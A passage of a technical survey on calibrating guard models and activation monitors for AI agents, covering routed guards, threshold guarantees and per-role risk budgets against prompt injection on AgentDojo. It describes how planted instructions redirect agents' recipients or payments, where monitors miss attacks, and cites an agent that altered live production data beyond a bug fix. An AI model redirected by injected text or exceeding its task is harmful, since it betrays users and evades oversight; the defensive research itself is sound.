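| Physical harm | 78.6 | 73.1 | 78.3 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.5 | 82.6 | 82.8 |
| Social risks | 70.7 | 68.9 | 74.2 |

The agent safety specialist far outperforms even a single guard with more than ten times as many parameters. In other domains, the specialists have little or no advantage, and the larger single guard is better on social risks. Enlarging the specialists to 4B or 8B parameters improved performance only slightly, so an operator can add a domain with a small specialist.

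Another experiment shows how much the benefit of specialization depends on the router. It replaced the specialists with five general guards that each covered all categories and differed only in their random training seed. With a 0.6B router, choosing two of these general guards gave a slightly better average over categories than RouteGuard, but with a 4B router, RouteGuard did better. Specialists gain more from good routing because choosing the wrong specialist hurts performance more than choosing the wrong general guard.

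A general guard avoids this dependence and has only one model to calibrate. It can also perform well on material it was not trained on. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) presents LLaDA-Guard, a single model that compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain a text. Its average F1 across six held-out datasets was 84.9, the highest of 13 guards.

Even a single guard can have different error rates on different case types, though. AutoMonitor-Bench has 3,010 samples and pairs each example of misbehaviour with a harmless response to the same task, so miss and false alarm rates can be computed for each kind of misbehaviour. DeepSeek-V3, used as a monitor, missed 1% of safety and permission violations and 33% of cases of sycophancy and bias, in which a hint draws a model into a wrong answer. Its false alarm rates were 47% and 21%, respectively. GPT-4o-mini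 missed more of the safety violations (49%) than of the sycophancy cases (29%). Both are older models, but the reversal matters for any routed monitor because a case type that is easy for one detector may be hard for its replacement, so a developer can't carry thresholds over from one to the other.

### What is known about guard models' scores

RouteGuard produces no overall risk score that a developer could calibrate. The router lists domains, the specialists output categories, and the union of those categories determines the verdict. F1 measures only the verdicts, so, like the AUROC, it does not show whether scores are calibrated.

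A developer could instead read probabilities from the models' outputs, but would then need a new rule for combining them. If two specialists each give a calibrated probability of 0.2 that there is a violation in their domain, the probability of at least one violation can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, depending on how often the two occur together. The developer would also need to fit each specialist's score on the cases the router sends it, as in the two-type example.

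Guard models' own probabilities are often poorly calibrated. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guards on 12 datasets and found most of them overconfident. The lowest average calibration error for any guard was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses. WildGuard, which had the lowest average on prompts, ranged from 4.4% on one dataset to 33.8% on another. On jailbreak prompts, it had an F1 of 92.8 but a calibration error of 34.9%, so its confidence was unreliable even though its verdicts were good. Rescaling the scores after training reduced the calibration errors.

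Newer guards are still miscalibrated. Lek and colleagues measured an average calibration error of 8.75% for LLaDA-Guard, the lowest of the 13 guards they tested, and 13.8% for Qwen3Guard-8B. Qwen3Guard-0.6B, the base model for RouteGuard's specialists, averaged 16.6%. Its error was 3.3% on one set of responses, 28.8% on OpenAI Moderation and 34.4% on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Fine-tuning will have changed the specialists' scores, so these numbers do not carry over to RouteGuard, but the variation between datasets makes it risky to assume that one score map would suit all its routes.

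These studies test whether the guard's confidence in whichever verdict it gave is calibrated, which is a weaker test than whether its probability of harm is calibrated. If "unsafe" verdicts are overconfident and "safe" verdicts equally underconfident, the two errors can cancel.

Training methods also affect whether scores are usable. *UniGuard* (2026) adds a training term that ties a guard's confidence to how reliably it labels the same case in different formats. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guards for text and images. The guard that outputs only a label had a calibration error of 4.3%. For the guard that reasons first, 99.8% of scores were practically 0 or 1, which left almost no room to adjust a threshold. When its false alarm rate was held to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its detection rate.

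In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), guards ranked one class of harmful robot instructions almost perfectly but still needed new thresholds, because their old ones came from chat prompts.

Monitors for agents often give a severity score instead of a probability. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) measures calibration as closeness to a reference severity. It covers 16 language models that scored 2,904 records of coding agents from 1 to 10. The researchers had inserted failures of five kinds, such as exposed passwords and unwanted deletions. In one case, an agent asked to fix a bug ran a full production pipeline and changed live data. The reference score was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 2 and GPT-5.5 gave 7, so an alarm threshold of 7 would catch this case with GPT-5.5 but miss it with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

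Apollo Research told each model which kind of failure to look for, so the models worked as if behind a perfect router. Even so, a single model's average error differed by up to 0.9 points between kinds of failure. Deletions were the easiest to score for nearly every model, and failures to follow instructions were the hardest for most. Asking the same model several times reduced random variation but not its bias, whereas averaging models from different companies cancelled some of the bias. The reference scores come from a pipeline of language models, which the researchers adjusted until it matched their own judgement in 99 of 100 checked cases. The results therefore measure agreement with that pipeline, and any bias it shares with the tested models would not appear as error.

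## One alarm threshold across several tool suites: an audit of activation monitors

An activation probe is a small classifier that computes a score from a model's activations. The model already produces these activations as it runs, so a probe adds little computation, and it can score an action before an agent takes it. Google has built such probes to detect misuse of Gemini.

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Xueping Gao of Alibaba Cloud examined whether probes that rank cases well can also stay within a false alarm budget. One of the four tests used *AgentDojo* (2024), a prompt injection benchmark. Its tasks come in four suites: Workspace (email, calendar and files), Slack (messages and web pages), Banking and Travel. Gao applied one threshold to all four suites, so the test shows what can happen when a monitor ignores case types.

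### The four settings

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | When it reads the activations | One unit | Harmless units for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether an input is high-stakes | At the input | One input | 69 |
| LASR | Whether a model will refuse | Before the response | One request | 372 |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will carry out a planted instruction | Just after the agent reads it | One case, attempted ten times | 100 |
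| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a web agent's task will fail | Before each browser action | One task template | 23 |

Only AgentDojo concerns misbehaviour directly. In the other settings, a "harmless" unit is one where the predicted event did not happen.

In each setting, Gao compared a probe with a text-based monitor and with a joint monitor that combined the two. For AgentDojo, the text-based monitor used word statistics, the names of the tools and suite, and three forecasts from a larger language model. A fixed model computes its activations from the text it has read, so an ideal monitor with the same text could always do at least as well as a probe. Real text monitors fall short of that ideal, and adding a probe improved detection in two settings. With the false alarm rate limited to 5%, the joint monitor detected 64% of high-stakes inputs, compared with 38% for the text-based monitor. For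 refusals, the joint monitor detected 72% and the text-based monitor 61%.

### Rows and units

Benchmarks often count each step or attempt as a separate row, but a reviewer deals with whole tasks. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of harmless rows, and a harmless task gives it ten independent chances to raise an alarm. The probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{10}=40.1\%.$$

With 20 independent chances of an alarm at 5% each, the rate per task is 64.2%. With ten chances, the rate per task would be 5% if the alarms always occurred together and 50% if no two ever did, so the rate per row alone doesn't determine the rate per task. To hold the rate per task at 5% over ten independent chances, a developer would need a rate per row of about 0.5%.

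The number of decisions also determines the reviewers' workload. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), a study of detectors for industrial plants, gives the example of a detector that decides every 30 seconds. It makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a false alarm rate of 1% means about 29 false alarms daily.

For AgentDojo, Gao measured results by case. Each case combines one user task with one planted instruction, and the agent attempted it ten times. Among cases with at least one harmless attempt, the false alarm rate is the share in which a harmless attempt triggers an alarm. The detection rate is the same measure for harmful attempts, so a case with both kinds of attempt counts toward both rates.

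Scoring each case over ten attempts suits a system that retries tasks, but the results would differ for an agent that runs once. When Gao recalculated the thresholds for a single attempt per case, the text-based monitor detected 5 of 14 harmful cases at the 5% budget, compared with 2 of 38 with ten attempts. More attempts give harmless cases more chances of a high score, which raises the threshold.

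### Choosing the threshold

Gao used a rule that keeps the true false alarm rate within budget for at least 95% of calibration sets. This is stricter than the conformal recipe described earlier, which controls the rate only on average. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) developed the rule in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* for problems such as disease diagnosis and spam filtering.

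The rule uses an order statistic, meaning a score picked by its rank. The developer takes the highest harmless score from each of $n$ calibration units and sets the threshold at the $r$-th highest of these. If the units are independent draws from the same source as future ones, then for a budget $\alpha$

$$\Pr[\text{true false alarm rate}>\alpha]\;\le\;\sum_{j=0}^{r-1}\binom{n}{j}\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{n-j}.$$

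The right-hand side is the probability that fewer than $r$ of the $n$ units fall in the top $\alpha$ of the harmless distribution. The developer picks the largest $r$ that keeps this probability at or below a tolerance $\delta$, here 5%. With 100 AgentDojo units, the threshold is the fifth-highest score for a 10% budget and the second-highest for a 5% budget. Under the average-rate recipe, they would be the tenth-highest and the fifth-highest.

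The safest available threshold is the highest score, $r=1$, which leaves only the term $(1-\alpha)^n$. If that is still above $\delta$, no lower score will do, as *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out. The minimum number of units is therefore

$$n\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

At 95% confidence, this requires at least 59 independent harmless units for a 5% budget, as mentioned earlier, and 29 for a 10% budget. With only the minimum of 59 units, the actual false alarm rate would average 1.7%, so most of the 5% budget would go unused and the monitor would miss harmful cases it could have caught.

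ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 harmless calibration units, too few for either budget, so Gao set no threshold and did not count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success.

A monitor can also fail to raise alerts for reasons that more data would not fix. *PrefixGuard* (2026) tested monitors that warn of agent failures, with a 10% limit on false alarms, and 25 of 48 runs raised no alerts. The scores had only a few levels, and successful agents reached the top level so often that alerting on it would have exceeded the limit.

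### High AUROC, few detections

Gao kept the units for training and calibration separate, and in AgentDojo no user task appeared in more than one of the training, calibration and test sets. Gao fixed the models and thresholds before the AgentDojo test, recorded digital fingerprints of them, ran the test once and kept the failed runs. The tests on high-stakes inputs and refusals were retrospective, because earlier results on those benchmarks were known. The table shows the joint monitor's results.

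| Setting | AUROC | False alarms, 5% budget | Detections, 5% budget | False alarms, 10% budget | Detections, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| LASR | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

Gao required a detection rate of at least 80% at both budgets, and no setting met this. The 80% figure was chosen for the project, and a developer with other safeguards might accept less, but the AgentDojo result at the 5% budget would be hard to accept under any standard. A second probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 for single attempts but detected none of the 38 harmful cases.

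### The 10% budget that became 20%

The AgentDojo test covered 82 cases. Of these, 75 had at least one harmless attempt, 38 had at least one harmful attempt, and 31 had both.

| Monitor | False alarms, 5% budget | Detections, 5% budget | False alarms, 10% budget | Detections, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-based | 2 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 15 of 75 (20.0%) | 22 of 38 |
| Activation probe | 0 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 14 of 75 (18.7%) | 20 of 38 |
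| Joint | 0 of 75 | 1 of 38 | 15 of 75 (20.0%) | 22 of 38 |

All three monitors raised nearly twice as many false alarms as the 10% budget allowed. The excess is larger when measured against the expected rate. A threshold set at the fifth-highest of 100 scores should give a false alarm rate of about 5% on average, or about four false alarms in 75 cases, but the probe raised 14.

Gao calculated how likely this would be if the calibration and test cases came from the same source. When all 175 harmless scores are ranked together, the probe's 14 false alarms and the four highest calibration scores fill the top 18 places. Without a shift, test cases would fill about eight of those places on average, and the probability of their filling 14 or more would be 0.17%, or about 1 in 570. This calculation already allows for bad luck in choosing the threshold.

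The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, which is doubtful. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), the 105 cases in the Slack suite come from combining 21 user tasks with five planted instructions, and the Banking and Travel suites have the same structure. Cases built on the same user task may have similar scores. The 75 test cases would then carry less information than 75 independent ones, so the true probability is likely higher than 0.17%. Either way, the certified threshold did not hold on new user tasks. The test can't establish whether the mix of suites changed or the scores changed within them.

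Other detectors have had the same problem with new tasks. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) studied guardrails that rely on text similarity. One threshold flagged none of 192 harmless calibration replies. When the request templates and source formats changed, it flagged 7.8% of harmless replies from one model and 35.9% from another.

A probe can still rank cases well after such a change even when its calibration gets worse. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, studied a probe for rule violations in 20 regulatory domains. When they applied it to a domain it had not been fitted on, its AUROC fell only from 0.952 to 0.943, but its calibration error rose from 2.3% to 15.6%. They advise setting a new threshold for each domain.

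### All detections in one suite

At the 5% budget, the text-based monitor's pooled false-alarm rate was below the limit, at 2.67% (2 of 75 cases), but both false alarms were in the Slack suite, where the rate was 14.29% (2 of 14). Every detection by the three monitors in the table was also in Slack, and they raised no false alarms in the Workspace, Banking or Travel suites.

The false alarms alone are weak evidence that Slack differs from the other suites. With 2 false alarms in 14 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the Slack rate runs from about 2% to 43%, so the true rate could be within budget. If the two false alarms had fallen on harmless cases at random, both would have landed in Slack only 3% of the time, but nobody had singled out Slack beforehand, and the chance that both would land in the same suite is at least 24%. The lack of detections elsewhere matters more to an operator,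 who could easily read the pooled 2.67% as a sign that the monitor was working in every suite.

The 38 harmful cases fell short of the 40 that the test plan required, so Gao labels the result "support-insufficient". Gao also notes that the test used one 7-billion-parameter model, one layer of its activations and one type of attack, and that no attacker adapted to the monitor. Gao does not conclude that activation monitors fail in general.

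### What a threshold for each type would require

The obvious remedy is to calibrate each suite separately, perhaps with its own risk budget, but each suite must then meet the minimum sample size. *When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026), a study of surgical videos, calculated this minimum for 90% confidence. The other columns apply the same formula.

| Error budget | One type, 90% confidence | One type, 95% confidence | Four types, 95% confidence in each | Four types, 95% confidence in all at once |
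|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 116 | 168 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 236 | 344 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 1,196 | 1,748 |

The values in the last column are larger because each of the four guarantees needs 98.75% confidence to give 95% confidence that all four hold. With 95% confidence in each, the chance that all four hold could be as low as 80%.

Gao had 100 harmless calibration units across all four suites. About a fifth of all cases went to calibration. A fifth of Slack's 105 cases is 21, which is too few even for a 10% budget. Repeating each case more often would not help, because repeated attempts at one case are not independent units.

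Xiang and colleagues instead used a single threshold strict enough for every group. Their system monitors gallbladder operations and confirms, before the surgeon places the first clip, that the key anatomy is properly exposed. They limit how often it confirms exposure in videos that a panel of three experts judged insufficient. They were most concerned about disputed videos, where one of the three experts disagreed with that verdict. One dataset had 135 disputed videos for calibration, enough for an error budget of 10% or 5% but not 1%. Another had 20, fewer than the 22 needed for a 10% budget.

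An ordinary threshold set to allow a 10% error rate wrongly confirmed 25 of 238 insufficient test videos (10.5%), but 8 of the 39 disputed ones (21%). The stricter threshold wrongly confirmed 2 of the 39, but it confirmed only 10% of the adequate videos in time, compared with 35% for the ordinary threshold. A threshold with a weaker guarantee, which controlled each group's error rate only on average, also wrongly confirmed 2 of the 39 and confirmed 18% of the adequate videos in time.

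With a shared strict threshold, a routed monitor needs each case's group label only during calibration, so routing mistakes in operation can't lead to the wrong threshold. But the most difficult group determines the threshold for all the others, and if any group is below the minimum size, the system never confirms anything. With separate thresholds, only the small group would lose its coverage.

### A second example from intensive care

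Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, found a similar gap between a pooled guarantee and performance on one case type. Of the 5,037 hospital alarms they studied for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm, about 71% were false. Their system keeps an alarm, silences it or leaves it for review. They set its thresholds so that, with 95% confidence, at most 5% of silenced alarms would be genuine.

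In 6% of evaluations, the patient's record had no usable pulse signal. Of the alarms the system silenced in this group, 16 of 213 (7.5%) were genuine, which is 2.6 times the rate when all the signals were present (180 of 6,133, or 2.9%). These counts combine three training runs that reuse the same alarms, so they are less informative than counts of separate alarms would be. The group's rate exceeded 5% in two of the three runs, while the pooled rate stayed within budget in all three.

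This does not violate the guarantee, which covers only the pooled rate. Across both groups, 196 of the 6,346 silenced alarms were genuine, or 3.1%. Patients without a pulse signal accounted for only 3.4% of the silenced alarms, so they have little effect on the pooled rate. Even if 137 of their 213 silenced alarms (64%) had been genuine, the pooled rate would still have been just under 5%.

The 7.5% is a share of silenced alarms, so it does not show whether a genuine alarm is more likely to be silenced when the pulse signal is missing. That comparison would require the total number of genuine alarms in each group.

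Syed and Yasaei considered certifying each group separately but concluded that the small groups had too little data. Their method also requires stronger evidence as the number of candidate policies grows. They estimated that certifying a 5% budget in every run would take about 2,000 labelled alarms with 59 candidates and about 4,000 with 885, but they had 1,555. If the true rate in the group without a pulse signal is near 7.5%, more data would not help, because no valid test should certify that policy at 5%. The hospital could instead never silence alarms when the pulse signal is missing, which would give up about 3% of the silenced alarms.

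## A separate risk budget for each kind of tool-call argument

Gao had too few cases to calibrate each tool suite separately. A developer can instead divide an agent's actions by what each argument of a tool call does. Recipients, for example, occur in email, chat and banking tools, so calibration examples of recipients can be pooled from every suite. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses this division in role-stratified conformal risk control, which gives each kind of argument its own threshold and its own risk budget, a limit on how often an attack may get through.

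### Recipients and email bodies

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page should determine the body of the email but have no influence on who receives it. A monitor that checks only whether untrusted text influenced the call will either block this ordinary task or let the page redirect the message. Similarly, an agent paying an invoice may have to read the amount from an email, but hidden text in that email should not change which account receives the money.

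Fan and colleagues sort arguments, also called fields, into six roles. Targets are destinations such as recipients, accounts and web addresses. Commands are code or queries that a tool will execute, and credentials are secrets such as passwords. Content is text such as an email body. Selectors pick the object to act on, and control fields change how a tool behaves. Their system, PACT, applies fixed rules about which sources may fill each role. Rahman and colleagues use the same roles as case types but replace the fixed rules with a score and an adjustable risk budget. A developer can then set a tight budget for targets and a loose one for content.

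### The loss and the threshold

The monitor measures how similar each field's value is to the untrusted text the agent has read and to the user's request. It subtracts the second similarity from the first and rescales the result to between 0 and 1. A recipient that appears in a web page but not in the request therefore gets a high score. If the score is above the threshold, the monitor restores a trusted value if one is available, and otherwise withholds the field or refers it to a person.

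A field is violated if untrusted text has changed its value against the user's intent. For a field $x$ with score $s(x)$ in role $r$, the loss at threshold $\tau$ is

$$L_r(x;\tau)=\mathbf{1}\{s(x)\le\tau \text{ and } x \text{ is violated}\}.$$

The loss is 1 if a violated field gets through and 0 otherwise. The violation rate $V(r)$ is the average loss over all fields in the role, and the budget $\alpha(r)$ limits it. Unlike Gao's budgets, which limited false alarms, these limit missed attacks, so blocking harmless fields never counts against them.

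With $n_r$ calibration fields in the role, the threshold is

$$\hat\tau(r)=\sup\Big\{\tau:\ \frac{1}{n_r+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n_r}L_r(x_i;\tau)+1\Big)\le\alpha(r)\Big\}.$$

This is the most permissive threshold that stays within budget even if the next field is violated and gets through. The added 1 accounts for that field. With 299 calibration fields and a budget of 1%, the sum plus 1 can be at most 3, so the monitor can let through at most two violated calibration fields.

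The formula is a case of conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*. They prove that the expected loss on a new field is at most the budget $\alpha(r)$. If the developer could include the new field when choosing the threshold, the average loss over all $n_r+1$ fields would be at most $\alpha(r)$. Under exchangeability, the new field is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss would also be at most $\alpha(r)$. The real threshold is at least as strict, because the added 1 is the largest loss the new field could have, and a stricter threshold cannot raise the loss. The proof fails for losses that can rise as the threshold gets stricter.

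The violation rate counts harmless fields in its denominator, so it depends on how common attacks are. If attackers targeted only 1% of recipient fields, a monitor that allowed everything would meet a 1% budget. In the test data, attackers altered 85% to 94% of the target fields, so this made little difference. For ordinary traffic, Rahman and colleagues suggest calibrating on attacked fields alone, which limits the share of attacks that get through no matter how rare attacks are.

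### What a pooled budget permits

Suppose a developer sets one budget $\alpha$ for the average violation rate over all fields, and role $r$ makes up a share $p_r$ of them. Every term in the average is zero or positive, so

$$p_r V(r)\;\le\;\sum_t p_t V(t)\;\le\;\alpha,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad V(r)\le\frac{\alpha}{p_r}.$$

This is the bound given earlier for pooled guarantees. It cannot be improved, because the role's rate equals $\alpha/p_r$ if all the violations fall in that role and use up the whole budget.

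Target fields (recipients and accounts) made up about 12% of the fields in the tests. A pooled budget of 1% therefore permits a violation rate of up to 1%/0.12, or about 8%, in those fields. Their share varied from 6% to 21% between models, which gives limits of about 17% and 5%, respectively.

A developer could compensate by tightening the pooled budget to $\alpha p_r$, here 0.12%. That would hold targets to 1%, but the monitor would have to be just as strict even if every violation were in email bodies and no recipient were at risk. Rahman and colleagues prove that a monitor calibrated only on scores and average losses can't avoid this unnecessary strictness. They construct two sets of traffic with identical scores and average losses, one with all its violations in the rare role and the other with none there. Such a monitor has to behave the same way in both.

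Actual violation rates can stay below the limit. With GPT-4o on *AgentDojo*, a pooled budget of 10% led to violations in 10.5% of target fields, while the bound would permit 83%. The result was much worse on InjecAgent, another prompt injection benchmark. With GPT-4o-mini, every attacked target field got through, even though the overall violation rate was 2.9%, within a 10% budget.

Rahman and colleagues also tested several schemes that gave serious violations more weight but kept one threshold for all roles. At a target budget of 1%, each scheme either went over budget on some models, with violation rates as high as 21.2%, or cut the share of completed tasks to 0.4% on one model.

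### The floor and the credential role

The threshold formula adds 1 even if no violated calibration field gets through, so the smallest budget a role can meet is $1/(n_r+1)$. A 1% budget therefore requires at least 99 fields. If a role's budget is below $1/(n_r+1)$, the only safe policy is to block every field in the role.

The target role had 145 to 531 calibration fields per model, which is enough for a 1% risk budget. But with 145 fields, that budget doesn't allow even one violated calibration field through, so the threshold has to be below the lowest score of any violated field, however many harmless fields score higher.

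The credential role had between 0 and 22 calibration fields per split. With 22, the floor is 4.3%, and with none it is 100%. The average floor ranged from 6.7% for GPT-4o to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, so no model could support a separate 1% budget for credentials.

Rahman and colleagues therefore pool credentials with targets and commands and set one threshold for the group. The group's floor is between 0.14% and 0.49%, low enough for a 1% budget, but the certificate covers only the group's average, and the $\alpha/p$ bound still applies to each type within the group. For GPT-4o, a floor of 0.20% implies about 500 calibration fields, of which at most 22 were credentials. The tightest limit that a 1% group budget can guarantee for the credential violation rate is therefore about 23%.

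No credential violations occurred in the tests, but the six models together supplied only about 91 credentials. The sample-size rule for high-confidence thresholds requires about 300 for a 1% budget. Fields from the same episode may also be correlated, so Rahman and colleagues recommend calibrating on whole episodes if an agent often fills several fields of the same role.

### Frozen and recalibrated thresholds

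The experiments used recorded runs of six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-7B. Rahman and colleagues randomly split the recordings into calibration and test sets 20 times and replayed the scores without running the agents again.

To test the effect of a shift, they calibrated on one source and switched to eight conditions with a different model or kind of attack. The budget for targets was 2%. The table gives the average share of conditions that met it and the highest violation rate in any condition, averaged over the 20 repetitions. "Uncorrected" thresholds omit the conformal correction.

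| Threshold | Calibration data | Conditions within budget | Highest violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for all roles, uncorrected | Before the shift | 65.6% | 2.9% |
| One for all roles, conformal | Before the shift | 57.5% | 5.2% |
| One per role, uncorrected | Before the shift | 100% | 0% |
| One per role, conformal | Before the shift | 100% | 0% |
| One per role, uncorrected | After the shift | 89.4% | 2.9% |
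| One per role, conformal | After the shift | 97.5% | 0.8% |

With frozen thresholds, the improvement came from separating the roles, and the conformal correction added nothing. The correction accounts for a small calibration sample, but it cannot keep a rare role's violations from being hidden when results are averaged across roles.

Recalibrated thresholds met the budget less often than frozen ones, probably because the frozen thresholds were stricter than necessary. Recalibration lets a threshold use more of its budget, so the threshold will sometimes exceed it by chance. The correction raises compliance from 89.4% to 97.5%.

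Only the recalibrated conformal thresholds have a guarantee in the new conditions. For a frozen threshold, Rahman and colleagues prove that the expected violation rate is at most the budget plus the total variation distance between the old and new data. This distance is the most that any event's probability differs between the two. It is usually too large and too hard to estimate for the bound to be useful.

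A harder test used three of AgentDojo's tool suites for calibration and the fourth for testing. Six models and four suites gave 24 conditions, again with a 2% budget.

| Frozen threshold | Conditions within budget | Highest violation rate | Harmless fields modified or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for all roles, uncorrected | 14 of 24 | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| One for all roles, conformal | 12 of 24 | 5.0% | 38.6% |
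| One per role, uncorrected | 19 of 24 | 3.8% | 33.0% |
| One per role, conformal | 24 of 24 | 1.5% | 42.2% |

Blocking more fields does not fully explain this, because the single conformal threshold interfered with 38.6% of harmless fields but met the budget in only half the conditions. But the monitor that met the budget in every condition also interfered most. Gao's threshold failed on new tasks by raising too many false alarms, which a budget for missed attacks would not measure.

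To test gradual drift, Rahman and colleagues added increasing noise to the detector's scores over nine stages. With a single frozen threshold, the violation rate rose from 1.7% to 5.7%. It stayed between 0.5% and 1.0% with frozen, uncorrected per-role thresholds, and between 0.1% and 0.5% with conformal per-role thresholds recalibrated at every stage. But they also report that the violation rate with frozen per-role thresholds exceeds 2% once the total variation distance reaches about 0.41. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.5% to 1.0% range unless individual models exceeded the budget while the stage averages stayed below it.

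They propose measuring this distance to decide when to recalibrate. But its correlation with the violation rate was only 0.10 when the per-role thresholds were frozen, so it would be a poor warning signal. At a distance of 0.41, the proven upper limit on the violation rate is 43%.

### The cost to harmless tasks

Under shift, the per-role conformal monitor modified or blocked 30.6% of harmless fields. Without shift and with a 2% budget, it modified or blocked between 8.4% and 26.1%, depending on the model.

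A single blocked field can stop a whole task. With three fields, each blocked independently at this rate, the monitor would interrupt 67% of tasks. Without any defence, the agents completed 35.1% of tasks, and 39.7% of attacks succeeded. With the per-role monitor, no attacks succeeded, but the agents completed only 9.9% of tasks when it rejected flagged calls, or 25.2% when it restored trusted values. With a monitor modelled on PACT, which used a per-argument threshold without a statistical guarantee, 2.1% of attacks succeeded, and the agents completed 27.2% of tasks when it rejected flagged calls, or 32.3% when it restored trusted values. This monitor interfered with only 6.6% of harmless fields.

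These completion rates are estimates from recordings. A live agent might find another way to finish a task after the monitor blocks a field, or it might make more mistakes.

Many harmless fields are flagged largely because the detector separates them poorly from violated ones. Its AUROC for target fields was 0.71, so the two groups' scores overlap, and a threshold low enough to catch almost every violated field also catches many harmless ones. In a test with attacks that left less evidence in the text, the AUROC of one score fell to 0.39, worse than chance. Recalibrated per-role thresholds still kept the violation rate at 0.04%, but only by modifying or blocking 84% of harmless fields.

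### Assigning the roles

Fan and colleagues assign roles automatically from each tool's schema, which lists its arguments with their names, types and descriptions. Fixed rules classify recipients, web addresses and file paths as targets, and message bodies and summaries as content. An ambiguous name such as "query" may be content in one tool, a selector in another and close to a command in a third. When the role is in doubt, the rules apply the more restrictive treatment.

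This router reads the tool's description rather than the text the agent is processing, so a planted instruction can't move a recipient to the content route unless the attacker also controls the description. On 20 real tools, the router assigned 87.1% of roles correctly. In Fan and colleagues' AgentDojo runs, its errors led to false blocks.

Rahman and colleagues tested errors in the role labels. With a 2% budget and 10% of labels wrong, the violation rate for targets was 1.9%, just within budget. With 30% wrong, it was 4.5%. A single threshold did worse, at 4.1% and 9.7%. Interpolating between the two points suggests that the 12.9% label error rate on the 20 real tools would give a violation rate of about 2.3%.

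The real figure could be lower if most mistakes send content arguments to a stricter route, or higher if most send recipient arguments to a more lenient one. The overall error rate does not show which kind of mistake is more common, which is a general problem with guessing types.

### When separate thresholds widen the gap

Per-type thresholds do not always bring error rates closer together. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* predicted how 4,591 Americans had rated the likely effects of AI on a five-point scale. For each person, the method produced a set of answers that should contain the true one 90% of the time. Coverage is the share of people whose set contains their true answer.

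When XGBoost, a model built from decision trees, used one threshold for everyone, coverage differed by an average of 13.5 percentage points between the best- and worst-covered of 12 groups defined by race and education. Using a separate threshold for each group widened the gap to 14.7 points. Separate thresholds also widened the gap for two other models, but narrowed it from 13.8 to 10.9 points for a baseline that ignored all information about the respondents.

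This is consistent with the per-type guarantee, which concerns each group's coverage averaged over many possible calibration sets. The researchers measured the gap within each of 100 random splits and then averaged the gaps. When they instead averaged each group's coverage over the splits, separate thresholds narrowed the range across groups from 86.7–92.3% to 89.7–93.5%. Separate thresholds therefore reduced the consistent differences between groups but added random variation from split to split.

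The size of these random differences depends on the number of calibration cases. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, give the distribution. For a group with $n$ independent calibration cases and no tied scores, the true coverage of the resulting threshold follows

$$\mathrm{Beta}(k,\;n+1-k),\qquad k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

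with a variance of roughly $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$. With ten cases and a 90% target, the coverage falls below 80% about 11% of the time. In the survey study, the smallest group had 32 calibration cases and the largest 355, which gives standard deviations of about 4.9 and 1.6 points. For one threshold fitted to all 1,383 cases, the standard deviation is only 0.8 points.

Noise also widens the gap between the highest and lowest of the 12 groups' measured coverage, because the test groups were about as small as the calibration groups. In simple random samples of that size, chance alone would produce an average gap of roughly 12 points even if every group's true coverage were exactly 90%. The study's splits balanced the answers within each group, which probably reduced the noise, but much of the measured gap may still be due to chance.

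But an operator can't dismiss the random differences, because a deployed monitor uses one set of thresholds, not an average over 100 sets. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, make this point about engineering models calibrated separately for different regions, such as parts of an aircraft. Like Gao, they prefer a guarantee for the single fitted threshold.

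Small groups can do much worse than in the survey. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, studied forecasts for people at risk of Alzheimer's disease, with a coverage target of 95%. For patients with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk, a pooled threshold achieved 95.6% coverage and a separate threshold only 57.8%. Many of the separate groups were below the floor, where the formula gives an infinitely wide forecast range, so Zhong and colleagues used the largest observed error instead. This gives an expected coverage of only $n/(n+1)$, or 75% with three cases.

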